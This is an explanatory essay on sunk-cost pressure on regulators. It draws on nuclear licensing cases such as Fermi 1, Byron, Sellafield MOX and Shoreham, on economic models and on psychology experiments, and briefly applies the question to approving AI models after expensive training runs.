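# Sunk-cost pressure on regulators when approval follows expensive construction or training

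## What is sunk-cost pressure, and where did the worry begin?

A sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can get back. Sunk-cost pressure is the push towards approval that a regulator faces when a developer has already paid for what it wants approved. It can arise wherever the law lets a developer build first and ask for permission to use the result afterwards. American politicians and judges argued about it in the 1950s and early 1960s, when private companies began to build nuclear reactors, and the argument reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

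The reactor in that case was Fermi 1, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was a breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses (about 1.2 times as much in this design). The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a consortium of 14 utilities and 7 equipment manufacturers, applied to build it in January 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, gave permission that August, despite a report from its own safety advisers that the Supreme Court later called "at best noncommittal". Three labour unions with members in the area objected. The Commission held long hearings in 1957 and confirmed the permit in 1958 and again in 1959, and PRDC kept building throughout.

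### Two approvals, with the money spent in between

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating licence to run it. A construction permit is an early gate, an approval that the developer must obtain before work starts, and an operating licence is a late gate, an approval required before the finished product can be used. The developer spends most of the money between the two.

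The Commission had to find that a plant would give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before it granted an operating licence. The Act was much less clear about what the Commission had to find before it granted a construction permit, and this was the central issue in the Fermi 1 case. The Commission's rules let it issue a provisional permit on incomplete information if it had reasonable assurance that a reactor of the "general type" could run safely at that site and that the company would supply the missing data later. The Commission admitted that nobody had yet positively established that a reactor like Fermi 1 could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. It expected research to settle the matter before the plant was ready, and argued that doing the research during construction would save several years.

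### Two opposite complaints

Congress had heard the worry before anyone applied to build Fermi 1. During the Senate debate on the 1954 Act, Hubert Humphrey, who opposed the bill, proposed that the Commission grant no construction permit until it had completed the procedures for a licence. Otherwise, he said, a company would already have put a large amount of capital into a reactor when the licence came up, and this would prejudice the Commission. He expected "considerable pressure, and justifiably so" in favour of approval. By "justifiably", Humphrey seems to have meant that a firm which the government had allowed to build would have a fair claim to operate. That is a different mechanism from an official's reluctance to see money wasted. Bourke Hickenlooper, the senator in charge of the bill, assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent, and Humphrey withdrew his amendment. Seven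 years later, judges were still disputing what the two men had agreed on.

Industry feared the opposite result from the same two-step procedure. At the 1954 hearings, witnesses for the utilities and for the Dow Chemical–Detroit Edison group, the predecessor of PRDC, complained that a company might invest large sums in a reactor and then lose the right to run it. They said this was unfair and would discourage the private investment that the bill's sponsors wanted. Congress did not change the text, either then or when industry repeated the complaint in 1955.

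Humphrey feared that the regulator would find it hard to refuse, while the companies feared that it might well do so. The two fears are compatible, since even a small chance of losing an entire reactor would seriously worry a bank. But neither is much evidence of how often regulators refuse. A full and binding decision before construction would have addressed both concerns, and US nuclear law later provided for something close to that, the combined licence.

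### The appeal court: pressure that "may be irresistible"

The unions' challenge reached the federal appeal court in Washington in 1960. In *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States*, Edgerton (1960) wrote for a two-to-one majority that the Commission had to make its full safety finding before construction. He relied partly on the exchange between Humphrey and Hickenlooper and partly on the fact that about two million people lived within 30 miles of the site. He thought any doubt about the law should be resolved in favour of safety.

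Edgerton also relied on a prediction about officials. PRDC put the cost of construction, research and administration at $44,020,000, and the Commission expected an overrun. If companies spent that much without assurance that the reactor could run safely, he wrote, the pressure to let it run anyway "will be great and may be irresistible".

The unions' right to sue, and so the court's power to hear the case, depended on the same prediction. They had to show that the permit harmed them, but they had argued that the harm would come from the reactor's operation, not from the building's presence. Edgerton let them sue because he thought it "plainly probable, in a high degree" that PRDC would get its operating licence if the construction permit stood.

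Judge Burger, dissenting from Edgerton's ruling, thought the majority had taken its premise "out of thin air". He wrote that commissioners swore oaths as binding as those of judges, and would not allow a dangerous plant to run because someone had put 40 or 50 million dollars into brick, mortar and steel. He added that the companies behind PRDC could afford to lose the money, and that a court could step in later if the Commission failed in its duty. He conceded that in a mature commercial field such as broadcasting, a large investment "might conceivably exert a subtle influence" on licensing, but he exempted reactors because the decision was so grave. He may be right about reactors, but he had no more evidence for his view than Edgerton had for the opposite one.

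### The Supreme Court: "at its own risk"

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on 12 June 1961. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, read the Act as a step-by-step scheme in which the Commission could leave the definitive safety finding until the operating licence. Reactor technology was changing fast, he reasoned, and engineers might solve apparently insuperable problems during construction. The Commission had followed the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and the congressional committee that oversaw it had never proposed a change. Brennan thought that Humphrey had asked for procedural safeguards, such as hearings and judicial review, and had not tried to change the safety standard. He also reasoned that companies would hardly have protested about the danger of a later refusal if a construction permit had guaranteed a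 licence.

Brennan then addressed the unions' fear, which he understood as a concern that the Commission could not be relied on to disregard PRDC's "enormous investment" completely. He replied that the government and the company had both conceded that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment when it ruled on an operating licence. He also noted that PRDC was building "at its own risk", with notice that all its money might be wasted, a warning that still appears in today's at-risk clauses. He added further checks: a public report from the safety advisers, a hearing open to the unions, review by the courts, and increases in power by steps, with a public hearing at each one.

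These replies settle less than they seem to. The concession concerned what commissioners could lawfully weigh, but a court has trouble detecting a consideration that officials never write down. The warning established who would bear the loss, but if the Commission refused approval, an idle reactor would still stand on the lakeshore. Brennan presumed that the Commission would hold firm, writing that the Court could not "assume that the Commission will exceed its powers". That is a reasonable rule for judges reviewing an agency before it has done anything wrong, but a very weak basis for predicting how agencies behave.

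### Douglas's two sources of momentum

Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. He argued that because the Act's section on construction permits contained no safety test of its own, the Commission had to apply the full test when it issued the permit or not at all. He also warned of sunk-cost pressure, writing that once "millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

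Douglas attributed the momentum to the desire to salvage the investment and to the agency's concern for its own record: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Burger had used the same phrase a year earlier for the opposite purpose. He wrote that PRDC might end up owning a $50 million white elephant, but that this would be just one of the unproductive steps any research programme has to take.

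The wish to save the investment can affect any official who has to rule on a finished plant, but the fear of blame is strongest in an agency that approved the start of the work and would now have to question its own earlier judgement. A regulator that first reviews a project at the late gate has less to be embarrassed about. An early gate with a weak test may therefore be worse, in this one respect, than no early gate, because it gives the agency a stake in the project without settling whether the project is safe.

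The Commission had an unusually large stake in Fermi 1. Midway through the 1957 hearings, it announced a contract to provide PRDC with up to $4,450,000 worth of research, consulting and training, and it waived the charge for nuclear fuel for up to five years. When members of Congress objected to the money, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, replied that PRDC had already spent very substantial sums in reliance on the promised help and in justice deserved to receive it. He was arguing from past spending while the safety case was still open. His argument concerned a subsidy, though, and he insisted that the contract prejudged nothing about safety. He took no part in the decisions of 1958 and 1959.

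None of the judges could check these expectations against past decisions, because this was the first contested licensing case the Commission had decided under the 1954 Act. The Supreme Court also ruled late in the project. The reactor's main cooling system had been filled with liquid sodium six months earlier, in December 1960, according to *Fermi – Unit 1*, a site history by today's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

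### What became of Fermi 1

PRDC did get permission to operate. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in August 1963 and spent about its first two years in low-power tests. In December 1965 the Commission granted a licence for high power, and PRDC began raising the output above 1 megawatt of heat. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi Reactor* (Tashimo, 1970) describes how, during a slow increase in power on 5 October 1966, operators noticed that the control rods were further out than normal for 31 megawatts and that several fuel assemblies were too hot. A zirconium plate had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium, and according to the NRC, two assemblies started to melt. The operators shut the reactor down, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity. The plant restarted three years and nine months later.

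The accident at Fermi 1 is weak evidence that Edgerton and Douglas were right about sunk-cost pressure. The Commission granted the licence, as Edgerton had predicted, but it would also have done so if later research had resolved its safety questions. A loose piece of metal caused the accident, whereas the safety advisers had worried most in 1956 about instability in the chain reaction. The outcome therefore does not show whether the Commission was under heavy sunk-cost pressure or any at all.

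### Four outcomes that look alike

Fermi 1 is more useful for sorting out what counts as a refusal. People often speak of a regulator "stopping" a project when any of four different things has happened:

- In a final refusal, the regulator decides that nobody may use the finished thing at all. This is the outcome that Humphrey and Douglas thought officials would struggle to choose. PRDC did not meet it when it first asked to operate.
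- In a delay until repair, the regulator withholds permission until the owner puts a fault right. After the 1966 accident PRDC found the cause, cleaned up and replaced fuel before the reactor ran again. The owner loses time and money but keeps the prospect of using the plant.
- Permission with limits lets the owner use the thing in a restricted way. Hanauer (1969), writing as chairman of the Commission's safety advisers, supported a restart at up to 200 megawatts of heat. The design maximum was 430, but 200 was also the most that the first load of fuel could deliver, so the limit may have cost PRDC little.
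- In a withdrawal, the owner gives up. PRDC decided in November 1972 to decommission Fermi 1, and Detroit Edison's *Description of the Proposed Change Evaluation* dates the permanent shutdown to the same month.

Some cases fit more than one of these categories. According to accounts of the plant's last year, the Commission also refused to extend the operating licence in August 1972, three months before PRDC gave up. The withdrawal was therefore partly a response to a refusal, although by then the reactor was old, had been through a long repair and needed new fuel. Anyone counting refusals has to decide how to classify such cases. Counting every delay as a refusal makes regulators look firmer than they are, while leaving out every withdrawal hides the owners who quit because they expected a refusal.

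### The same question about AI

The question arises again with artificial intelligence because developers also pay first. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, including any later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its better attempts. Release is when the developer lets outsiders use the model, and internal use is the developer's own use of it, whether or not it is later released. Nobody can test the finished model until the developer has paid for the training run, so a government that rules on models just before release does so after the cost of training is sunk. If officials cannot realistically refuse at that point, that is a reason to require approval before the most expensive runs start, much as Humphrey wanted for reactors. The comparison is inexact in at least one way, because PRDC could do nothing with its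 reactor until it had an operating licence, while an AI developer without permission to release a model may still be able to use it internally.

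## Why would money already spent change a regulator's decision?

A regulator that makes no error, fears no blame and wants only the best result for the public can be right to refuse a plant before construction and to approve the same plant afterwards. Edgerton, Burger and Douglas disagreed about whether commissioners could resist the pressure to approve a finished reactor, but they all took too narrow a view by treating giving in as a lapse.

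### A different answer without a mistake

Suppose a plant costs 5 to build and yields 6 over its life if it runs. Running it also causes expected harm H from accidents and routine pollution. Before construction, the gain of 6 must exceed 5 plus H, so the plant is worth approving only if H is below 1. After construction, the 5 can't be recovered whatever the regulator decides. A forward-looking comparison, which counts only future costs and benefits, then favors running the plant if H is below 6.

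If H is 3, the totals are as follows:

| | Never built | Built, then refused | Built and run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Yield | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | 0 | −5 | −2 |

At the early gate, refusing is worth 0 and approving is worth −2, so the regulator refuses. At the late gate, refusing is worth −5 and approving is still worth −2, so it approves. Its values and its evidence about the harm are the same both times.

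The two gates lead to different decisions for any harm between 1 and 6, a range as wide as the sum already spent. If the owner could sell the equipment for 4 after a refusal, the project would pass the late gate only if its harm were below 2, and the width of the range would shrink to 1. The width therefore depends on how much value a refusal would destroy, which may be much less than the developer has spent.

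The example holds H fixed, but in practice a regulator learns about the harm during construction, as Brennan stressed. Even so, any bad news that arrives then has to be much worse to stop the plant, because the threshold has risen from 1 to 6.

### When the law fixes a safety standard

This arithmetic applies only where the law lets a regulator weigh benefits against harm. The Atomic Energy Act's test of "adequate protection" instead sets a limit on harm. If the limit is 2, a plant with a harm of 3 fails at both gates, however much it cost and however useful its electricity would be. Brennan's assurance that the Commission could not consider PRDC's investment makes sense under such a test.

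Sunk-cost pressure must then affect decisions in another way. It may lead officials to interpret doubtful evidence more generously or to change the rules. Officials have plenty of room to be generous because the Commission's regulations require "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is a matter of judgement.

A dispute over the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois suggests how much room regulators have for judgement. The licensing board first withheld a licence because it doubted the quality checks on two contractors' work. It approved the plant in October 1984, after the owner, Commonwealth Edison, had reinspected a sample of that work. In *Intervenors' Supplemental Brief on Appeal*, the opponents' lawyers, Cassel and Wright (1984), complained that the sample took every fifth inspector's first 90 days of work, regardless of its importance to safety, and that too much of it concerned paperwork.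 The board thought the results were good enough to support a conclusion about all of the two contractors' work. Nothing in the brief shows that the cost of the plant swayed the board. But a board that slightly favoured approval could easily have accepted the sample for that reason, and its written decision would have looked much the same.

The Rockford League of Women Voters, one of the groups opposing Byron, had tried to get a decision earlier. In November 1980, with the plant half built, it asked the NRC to reopen the construction permit. It argued that the agency would never insist on costly safety changes once billions had been spent on the plant, especially as the utility was allegedly short of money. The NRC refused, and the League went to court. In 1982 Judge Richard Posner, like Edgerton in the Fermi 1 case, accepted the League's fear that the Commission would be "stampeded" into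 granting a licence as enough to give it the right to sue. Commonwealth Edison (1982) attached his ruling to a filing in the licensing case.

The League still lost. Byron was by then 80 to 90 percent complete, and Posner wrote that if the momentum existed, "it is by this time irreversible". He added that if the Commission really was the utility's captive, a second hearing before it would not help. Both points are hard to answer, but the first is uncomfortable because the League's argument about momentum was strongest when first made and weakened with every month that the agency and the court took to reply.

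### Building in order to be approved

In the worked example, the public loses 2 if a plant with a harm of 3 is built and run. A regulator would like to prevent that by announcing that it will refuse approval, but the developer has no reason to believe the announcement. Once the plant is built, the public loses 5 if the regulator refuses and only 2 if it approves, so a regulator that cares about the public will approve it. This is known as a commitment problem. If the developer keeps the whole yield and bears none of the harm, it earns 1 when the regulator approves and loses 5 when it refuses, so it will build whenever it thinks the chance of approval is above five in six.

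In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated the same difficulty with a flood plain. It may be best for everyone if nobody builds there, and the government may say it won't pay for dams. But people build anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once there are enough of them.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin (1995) worked out a fuller version for banks in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. They wanted to explain what the economist János Kornai had called the soft budget constraint, the tendency of socialist states to rescue loss-making firms again and again. Their model runs in this order, with simple numbers added here:

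1. An entrepreneur asks a bank for a loan of 1. The entrepreneur knows whether the project is good, so that it pays off quickly, or poor, so that it will need more money later. The bank cannot tell.
2. The bank lends. A good project repays it. A poor one has earned nothing by the end of the first period and needs a second loan of 1, after which it will return 1.5.
3. The bank compares the second loan with the return still to come. Since 1.5 is more than 1, it lends again, although it will have paid out 2 in all to get 1.5 back.
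4. The entrepreneur benefits personally from finishing a project and suffers if the bank closes it down. Foreseeing the second loan, the entrepreneur applies with a poor project too.

The bank makes no error at any step, but it would do better if it could commit in advance to refusing the second loan, because entrepreneurs with poor projects would then not apply. A regulator that decides whether to approve a plant after it is built is in the same position, except that the harm the public will bear once the plant runs takes the place of the second loan.

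Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy was to spread lending among small banks. A small bank cannot afford the second loan itself and has to bring in another lender. Because it will have to share the proceeds, it supervises the project less closely, the project returns less, and the second loan is no longer profitable. This imposes discipline by making a rescue unattractive to the lender that decides on it. A fixed safety standard similarly disciplines a regulator by removing the plant's yield from the decision. However, small banks also turn away slow projects that would have been worth financing, and a regulator with a fixed standard will sometimes leave idle a finished plant that would have done more good than harm.

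The model shows that developers have an incentive to build early, but not how many act on it. A company may also build early for more ordinary reasons, such as a customer's deadline or confident legal advice.

### A question the NRC stopped asking

US nuclear licensing used a balancing test as well as a fixed one. The National Environmental Policy Act required the NRC to consider whether anyone needed the power from a proposed plant and whether another source would do less environmental damage. Opponents could raise both questions before construction and again before operation, until the NRC removed the questions from the second hearing in 1982.

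The agency's lawyers gave the reasons in a draft of the proposed rule, which accompanies a memorandum by its executive legal director, *Proposed Rulemaking to Eliminate Need for Power and Alternative Energy Source Issues* (Shapar, 1981). The draft explains that before construction, the company has disturbed almost nothing at the site and has made only "a relatively small capital investment", so real alternatives exist, including building nothing. By the time of the operating licence, construction has already damaged the environment and the company has spent the money. The plant will bring some benefit even if demand has not grown, because it can replace older and more expensive plants. Utilities with licences did run their plants as much as they could.

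The lawyers then compared the remaining costs. A completed nuclear plant was clearly cheaper to run than a coal, oil or gas plant supplying steady power, so a slight environmental advantage for an alternative was unlikely to justify refusing a licence. They also assumed that if the NRC refused to license a finished plant, the utility's customers would eventually pay for it anyway, through higher rates or through the higher interest that nervous investors would demand.

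That last assumption is hard to reconcile with Brennan's point that PRDC was building at its own risk. Twenty years later the NRC's lawyers assumed that customers bore much of the risk, and they counted this in favour of letting a plant run.

In his memorandum, Shapar also objected that an earlier version by the agency's general counsel made cost look like the controlling factor. He thought cost mattered only after someone had identified an environmentally better alternative. For that case, however, his own draft still relied on running costs, excluding construction.

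The lawyers thought little would be lost, because nobody had ever shown at an operating-licence hearing that a viable and environmentally superior alternative existed. This supports the rule less than it seems to, because an alternative will nearly always lose to a plant whose construction costs no longer count, whether or not the plant was a good idea. A better defence of the rule is that opponents had already had a hearing on the question before the money was spent. But forecasts become outdated during construction. The NRC had granted Byron's permit in 1975, and by 1982 the League wanted to present newer evidence on demand, energy conservation and power generated by industry.

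Read objected to the rule in *Comments on NRC Proposed Rule*, arguing on behalf of an environmental law group at the University of North Carolina that every proceeding should consider the need for power and the alternatives. The Commission adopted the final rule on 4 March 1982 (NRC, *Forwards SECY-82-8A re final rule on need for power*, 1982). Shapar's draft had applied the change to cases already under way, except in special circumstances such as unexpected and serious environmental effects. The League asked for an exception at Byron, but the licensing board found in August 1982 that the League's evidence did not qualify. The board also rejected a request to examine the utility's finances, which another recent change had removed from operating-licence hearings.

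The rule did not change the safety finding, and the NRC still considered need and alternatives at the construction permit stage. The industry's trade body later asked the agency to drop both questions from siting, construction and operating reviews. The NRC refused in *Nuclear Energy Institute; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2003). On need and alternatives, the agency had therefore openly accepted what Humphrey suspected in 1954, that the construction permit settles the matter for practical purposes.

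### The Sellafield MOX plant

In one British case, the only approval that required weighing benefits against harms came late. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, wanted to make mixed oxide fuel, or MOX, from plutonium and uranium at Sellafield in north-west England. The local council gave planning permission in 1994. European law separately required that any new type of practice involving radiation be "justified", meaning that its economic, social or other benefits had to outweigh the damage to health. BNFL did not apply for the authorisation that raised this question until 1996, when it had almost finished the plant. Ministers ruled in its favour in October 2001.

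The consultants Arthur D. Little, who had prepared the economic case, put the expected gain to the country at £216 million in present value and the chance of some gain at 97%, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The cost of MOX*. They expected £159 million from running the plant, after allowing for things going wrong, and a loss of £58 million from cancelling it, mostly because BNFL would have to break existing supply contracts. The £216 million is the difference between those two figures, apart from rounding. This was a standard forward-looking comparison, so it left out the roughly £470 million that BNFL would have had to write off if the plant were cancelled, because that money was gone either way. Including it would have turned the gain into a loss of roughly £250 million.

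Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace challenged the decision. According to the summary of the judgment by the Court of Appeal (2001), they argued that an applicant could improve its chances by waiting until it had sunk most of the cost. They could also cite the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission concerning the implementation of Council Directive 96/29/Euratom* (1998), which advised governments to decide "as early as possible to reduce the influence of the already incurred costs". That advice was not binding, and the directive set no date for the decision.

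The High Court used the guidance to reject the campaigners' argument, holding that ministers had to ignore the construction costs. According to Estates Gazette's *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth and another)*, the judge reasoned that past costs could affect the balance only because governments would leave them out of it. If governments had to count them, as the campaigners argued, the timing of the decision would make no difference and the guidance would be pointless. He also found no evidence of bad faith in BNFL's timing, so the court did not decide that the company had built in order to win approval.

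BNFL's barrister told the appeal judges that refusal would have been "economic madness", according to The Irish Times' *BNFL claims the £470m 'sunk' in MOX plant is not relevant*. The judges dismissed the appeal in December 2001, on narrower grounds. They held that capital costs are part of the cost of a new practice and count for unbuilt plants, but that ministers did not have to count money already spent on the only plant under consideration. In a passage quoted by The Independent, they wrote that to pretend otherwise would be "to sacrifice reason on the altar of blind theory". The campaigners claimed a partial victory because future projects would have to count their construction costs, according to *Green groups win "partial victory" at Sellafield appeal* (2001). But Estates Gazette's note on the appeal records no duty to apply before building, so a company that built first could still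 hope for the treatment BNFL had received.

Brennan's argument in the Fermi 1 case relied on officials to disregard the money already invested. Officials did disregard it in the Sellafield case, and that is why the plant was approved. Ignoring past spending protects the public when a plant must meet a fixed safety standard. But if officials are weighing costs against benefits, it excludes the largest cost while still counting all the benefits that the money bought.

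The plant then performed terribly. In 2012 the British government released a redacted draft of its *Sellafield MOX Plant – Lessons Learned Review* (2012), which gives these figures:

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and commissioning | £280 million (board approval, 1993) | £484 million by early 2002 |
| Output | 120 tonnes a year | 13.8 tonnes in the plant's whole life |
| Financial result | £400 million gain in present value | £1,424 million net cost, before decommissioning |

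The plant produced 4.8 tonnes in its best year. Officials put the total loss at around £2.2 billion, including about £800 million for cleaning out and dismantling the plant. They added that without it, Britain would have faced substantial costs to deal with the plutonium another way.

About £940 million of the £1,424 million loss came on top of the construction bill, and the accounting rule did not cause that part. Ministers were right to leave out that £484 million bill, but they were badly misled about the future because the consultants had expected the plant to reach its target capacity within five years. An early gate might not have stopped the project either, because decision-makers in 1993 would have had BNFL's own plan, which projected a gain of £400 million. Still, the reviewers found that building before justification had left a damaging gap between construction and operation, and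 they advised building only "after justification is in place".

The owner eventually closed the plant without any regulatory refusal. NDA (2011), the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's statement of 3 August, explains that the earthquake in Japan had changed the commercial risks, since the remaining customers were Japanese, and that closure was the only reasonable way to spare taxpayers a future burden. This decision, too, rested on a forward-looking comparison, even though the country had by then lost far more on the plant than it had by 2001.

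### What the experiments found

The discussion so far concerns officials who reason correctly. Psychologists have studied a different effect, in which people persist with something because they have paid for it, even when they have no forward-looking reason to continue.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer ran the best-known experiments, in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked people to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 people told that the project was 90% complete, with $10 million invested, 41 chose to spend the last tenth of the budget on finishing it. Only 10 of 60 others said yes when told that the company had not started and could spend $1 million on such a plane. To test real behaviour, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned 60 buyers of theatre season tickets to pay the full $15 or a reduced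 price of $13 or $8. Those who paid in full went to about 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, and the others went to about 3.3. The difference faded in the second half.

For a regulator bound by a fixed standard, their more relevant result is that people who had already invested gave higher estimates of the chance that the project would succeed. If officials respond similarly, past spending could change their view of whether a plant is safe without any of them knowingly considering the money.

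A regulator, unlike those airline presidents, has spent nothing. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, for example, was paid for by a utility, not by the officials who had to rule on it. In *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, Christopher Olivola (2018) tested whether money spent by someone else still influences people's choices. In eight experiments with about 6,000 participants, he varied how much another person had paid for an option that the participant would otherwise like less. Participants leaned towards that option more when the other person had paid more for it. Having spent nothing therefore does not seem to protect a regulator completely from sunk-cost pressure.

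Personal responsibility may add to the effect, which is relevant to Douglas's remark about agencies and white elephants. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) had business students divide research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of a second budget of $20 million, while those who inherited the same bad choice gave it about $9 million. Arkes and Blumer, however, found only moderate support for a role of personal involvement.

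*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues, 2018) reports that, when given decision problems, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more inclined than ordinary citizens to continue a failing course of action after money had been spent on it. This finding is more relevant to a case like Sellafield, where ministers decided, than to a commission of appointed specialists.

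The basic sunk-cost effect is real but often modest. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a simple test of it with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups, asking whether they would go to a football match on a freezing day if they had paid for the ticket, or if it had been free. The two answers differed by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which psychologists regard as fairly small. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) had players of a computer game hunt for treasure on islands that cost different amounts to reach. They reported only small and erratic signs that players stayed longer on islands that had cost more.

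None of these experiments involved a regulatory agency. A licensing decision takes months, passes through specialist staff and public hearings, and ends in written reasons that a court may review. These procedures might remove the bias, or they might only produce better arguments for a conclusion that officials already favoured. In most of the experiments, people also decided whether to continue a project, whereas a regulator decides whether to let someone else expose the public to a risk. More fundamentally, an experimenter can change the past while holding the future constant, but real construction changes both, because a finished plant has cost money and is also closer to being useful. An observer who sees only that the regulator approved therefore cannot tell whether the decision came from bias or from a sound calculation.

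### Pressure from outside the agency

Past spending can also put pressure on officials through the people who would lose from a refusal. A project has few defenders beyond its sponsors while it exists only on paper, but once finished it also has workers, lenders and customers. A refusal hurts these identifiable people immediately, while most of the people it would protect do not know they would benefit.

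At Sellafield, the government that had to decide also owned the applicant, so a refusal would have left a state-owned company with the write-off. According to Nuclear Engineering International, consultants at Arthur D. Little warned that BNFL might also lose reprocessing contracts worth several hundred million pounds. In the United States, the NRC assumed that customers would pay for an unlicensed plant, which would give them an interest in seeing it run too. But if state regulators make shareholders bear the loss instead, customers may be glad to see a bad plant closed.

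A developer's financial weakness can also push a regulator toward either strictness or leniency. The League of Women Voters argued that Commonwealth Edison's alleged shortage of money was a reason to stop Byron, because a poor utility might skimp on safety. But it feared that the same shortage would make the NRC reluctant to demand expensive repairs. A regulator whose demands might make a utility insolvent has to consider who would then supply the electricity.

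Fear of blame can push a cautious official towards either approval or refusal. Officials who leave a completed plant idle have to defend the waste immediately. If they license it, they will probably never face an accident, but the blame would be far worse if one happened. A serious accident elsewhere may be enough to tip the decision towards refusal.

### When past costs deserve some weight

A decision influenced by past spending can still be a good one. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that responding to sunk costs is often rational. Past investment can be informative, because a company that has spent heavily on a design may have learned something about it. The company may also have used up the money it needed for an alternative, and a reputation for finishing projects can be worth keeping.

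Concern for its reputation can give a regulator reason to approve a finished plant or to refuse it. If it refuses plants that companies built in good faith under its own permits, it will discourage investment in plants that the public would want, as the industry complained in 1954. But if it always approves finished plants that are worth running, developers will learn to build first. To deter them credibly, it would occasionally have to refuse such a plant and accept the loss. The Sellafield campaigners were in effect asking for this when they wanted ministers to count money that nobody could recover. The Court of Appeal thought it absurd for a single plant that would have no successors, and on that assumption it was right, because there would be no later developers to deter.

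Fairness, which Humphrey seems to have had in mind, is a separate consideration. A company has a weaker claim to run a plant the government let it build if it had been warned that it was building at its own risk, and a weaker claim still if new evidence shows the plant to be dangerous. Even then, the claim is more to compensation than to permission, because a government can repay the company for its loss without exposing the neighbours to the reactor.

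## Who stopped Shoreham and Zwentendorf?

Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island in New York, and Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometres west of Vienna, were completed nuclear plants that never sold any electricity. Shoreham cost more than $5 billion. No safety regulator refused either plant, although they look like the best evidence that a regulator can refuse a completed plant, however much its owner has spent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted 4–0 to let Shoreham run at full power, and Austria's voters stopped Zwentendorf.

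### From $75 million to $5 billion

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a privately owned utility, announced Shoreham in the mid-1960s. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) gives the first cost estimate as $75 million. According to *Nuclear Waste* (Bolger and Twarowski, 2009), LILCO enlarged the design from 540 to 820 megawatts in 1968, which raised the estimate to $217 million and delayed the construction permit application by a year. Construction began in 1973. By the late 1970s the estimate had reached $2 billion, partly because the NRC had ordered design changes. LILCO finished the plant in 1983 or 1984 (newspapers of the time disagree) for well over $5 billion.

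Ross and Staw studied LILCO as a case of escalation, in which people keep investing in a failing course of action. Most earlier research concerned individuals, including the business students in Staw's 1976 experiment. At Shoreham, they could follow an organisation over 23 years. They found support for a temporal model, in which the forces that keep a project going change as it ages, and they used LILCO's exit to develop a theory of how such episodes end. McNamara (2002) mentions Shoreham and the Vietnam War as fiascos that researchers have explained by decision-makers' habit of wrongly taking past spending into account.

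That explanation concerns the builder, not the regulator, and is hard to confirm even for the builder. At each stage, LILCO could compare the cost of finishing with the value of a completed plant. If it kept underestimating that cost, it could have continued to the end without considering the money already spent.

LILCO had also planned reactors at Lloyd Harbor and Jamesport. Residents' opposition ended the Lloyd Harbor plan in 1970, and the Jamesport plan never reached construction. Shoreham's opponents had a much harder time once the plant existed.

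### A question nobody had settled before construction

In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Until then the NRC had assumed that good engineering made emergency planning unlikely to matter, and it gave the subject limited attention before construction. In 1980 it made an adequate emergency plan a condition of every operating licence. It wrote sixteen planning standards on the assumption that state and local governments would help prepare the plans.

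By then, LILCO had been building for seven years. Long Island is surrounded by water and has heavy traffic, and it was just as hard to leave in 1965. If regulators had seriously reviewed evacuation before construction, they could have considered whether the site was suitable while the company still had little to lose.

On 17 February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stands, resolved 15 to 1 that nobody could safely evacuate the county. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, ordered state officials not to approve any evacuation plan that LILCO sponsored. The company wrote its own plan and carried on. In July 1985 the NRC allowed it to run the reactor at up to 5% of full power for tests, before the evacuation dispute was settled.

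### The emergency-planning rule of 1987

Seabrook, a New Hampshire plant whose emergency zone extended into Massachusetts, soon had the same problem. In the autumn of 1986, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to draw up an evacuation plan for his side of the border. State officials told The Harvard Crimson, in *Dukakis to Fight Nuclear Rule*, that his refusal and Cuomo's had prompted the NRC to propose a new rule. The Commission put the rule out for comment in February 1987 and adopted it unanimously that October.

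The rule allowed a utility to get a licence without its neighbours' cooperation if it could show that:

1. it failed the planning standards wholly or substantially because state or local governments would not take part;
2. it had made a sustained, good-faith effort to persuade them;
3. its own plan gave reasonable assurance of adequate protection, judged by the same sixteen standards, with allowance for anything that only a government could do.

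The Commission's licensing board could also presume that, in a real accident, state and local officials would generally follow the utility's plan. The NRC called this the realism doctrine. A government could rebut the presumption, for example by offering an adequate plan of its own, but Suffolk County could not have done that without giving up its case that no adequate plan was possible. The presumption covered only officials. Education Week's *N.R.C. Acts on Nuclear Plant Evacuations* (1987) reported that teachers around Seabrook had announced they would not take part in an evacuation.

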